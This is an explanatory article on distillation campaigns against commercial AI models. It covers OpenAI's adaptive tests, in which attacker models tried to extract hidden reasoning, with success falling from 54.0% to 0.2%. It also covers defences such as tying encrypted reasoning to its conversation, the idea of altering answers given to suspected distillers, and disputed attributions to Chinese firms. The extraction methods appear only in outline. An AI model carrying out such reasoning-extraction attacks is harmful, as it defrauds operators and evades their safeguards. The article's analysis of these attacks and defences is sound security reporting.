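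On 20 November OpenAI gave results for its own new defences in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The results come from an adaptive test with automated attackers. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that six different models acted as attackers. They tried to recover reasoning either from an earlier request or from the current one:

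| Reasoning that the attackers wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A low success rate protects better against distillation than against jailbreaking, because a distiller needs a large collection of answers, while a jailbreaker may need only one. If the percentages are success rates per try, an attacker who always chose the easier target would have needed about two tries per success against the older system and about 110 against the newer one. Collecting 100,000 pieces of reasoning would then have taken about 185,000 tries before and about 11 million now, which should be much easier to notice.

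An adaptive test is stronger evidence than one with fixed prompts. But OpenAI ran this one on its own system, and real distillers may think of methods that the six attacking models didn't try. The model and the safeguards also changed together, so the two headline numbers don't show how much each contributed.

According to OKDiario, OpenAI trained the newer models to recognise extraction attempts and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs. It also tied the encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If somebody rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the encrypted reasoning. These changes block a method of attack without OpenAI having to identify the attacker.

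OpenAI separately looks for coordinated campaigns. When it confirms one, it acts against the whole network of accounts and shares what it has learned with other companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI took action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, and that the pace increased considerably over the summer. The increase could mean that there were more campaigns, that OpenAI got better at finding them, or that distillers divided their traffic among more accounts. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% measures only what happens when somebody tries to extract reasoning, not how many campaigns OpenAI detects.

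### Making answers less useful to copy

An operator that can't find every campaign can still try to make each answer less useful for training. Hiding the model's reasoning from all customers does this without requiring the operator to decide which customers are distillers. Anthropic has also had its models summarize their reasoning for customers.

It isn't certain how much this helps. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested defences that change what the teacher shows. When the teacher's answers left out the reasoning, the student scored 31.4% in mathematics, compared with 67.8% when they included it, but its coding ability didn't suffer. The other defences tested did little even in mathematics. Hiding the reasoning might therefore not have protected coding ability, which was a main target of the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns.

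OpenAI's own experiment also had mixed results. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that ordinary users see. OKDiario reports that the first copy usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the second copy did better at lower levels. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. The results suggest that the benefit of this protection depends heavily on how the distiller trains and runs the student.

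The US agencies recommend going further and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A student model trained on slightly worse answers should learn less, and the distiller may not find out until it has paid for the training. But according to the same advisory, some distillers use sophisticated systems to check the quality of answers and detect such countermeasures. They could compare answers from several accounts or repeat a question, and repeating questions has already weakened one such defence in laboratory tests.

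Altered answers could also harm innocent customers more than a block would. A customer whom the operator mistook for a distiller might receive slightly faulty code and use it, whereas someone whose request failed would know that something was wrong and could complain. Outsiders would find such mistakes especially hard to count, because the people affected wouldn't know to report them.

### Attribution

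Identifying the company behind a group of coordinated accounts takes further evidence. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, based on network addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that observed the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched request metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

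If the metadata are genuine and Anthropic read them correctly, they are good evidence that employees were involved. But Anthropic hasn't published the metadata, so outsiders can't look for other explanations. A reseller's network also makes it harder to tell who sent a request, because several customers can use the same accounts. Staff can also use a rival's model without training on its answers. The US agencies report that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for ordinary software development.

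OpenAI made a narrower claim about the July campaign, attributing a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. It said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group, and it didn't say how many of the 15,000 users were in that cluster. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it wouldn't share more "for security reasons". Publishing the evidence could help distillers avoid detection, but readers can't verify the attribution without it.

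The US government's accusations are broader. ASIS International reported that in April the White House alleged coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The September advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic originally accused, and describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI development. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

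In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and been careless about the dates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run without an OpenAI account. These oddities don't disprove the wider accusation, but they are a reason not to treat each item on the lists as established.

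The American companies also have commercial and political interests at stake. Anthropic used its February report to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, saying that Chinese companies' progress depends significantly on American models. Anthropic could be right about the accounts and still overestimate how much the copied answers contributed to that progress. Measuring their contribution would require knowing how the student model would have performed without them, and only the company that trained it could run that experiment.

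### What the accused say

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. The ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese developers. Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but this doesn't answer the more specific claim that companies used fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions.

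Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The agencies later claimed, in their September advisory, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Z.AI, which Anthropic accused in October of trying to copy Claude while developing GLM-5.3, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

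Some of the criticism concerns double standards. Tom's Hardware notes that one could accuse American AI companies of training on pirated books and other people's web articles. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to produce early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic restricts access to Claude, so the two companies may have allowed different uses of their models.

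Comparing the finished models wouldn't settle the dispute. If Kimi K3 sometimes wrote like Claude, it might have learned this from answers Moonshot requested from Claude, or from Claude's text that people had posted on the web, where any developer can collect it. Moonshot's training records could show where its data came from, and Anthropic's account records could show what Moonshot's staff requested. Neither company has made those records public.
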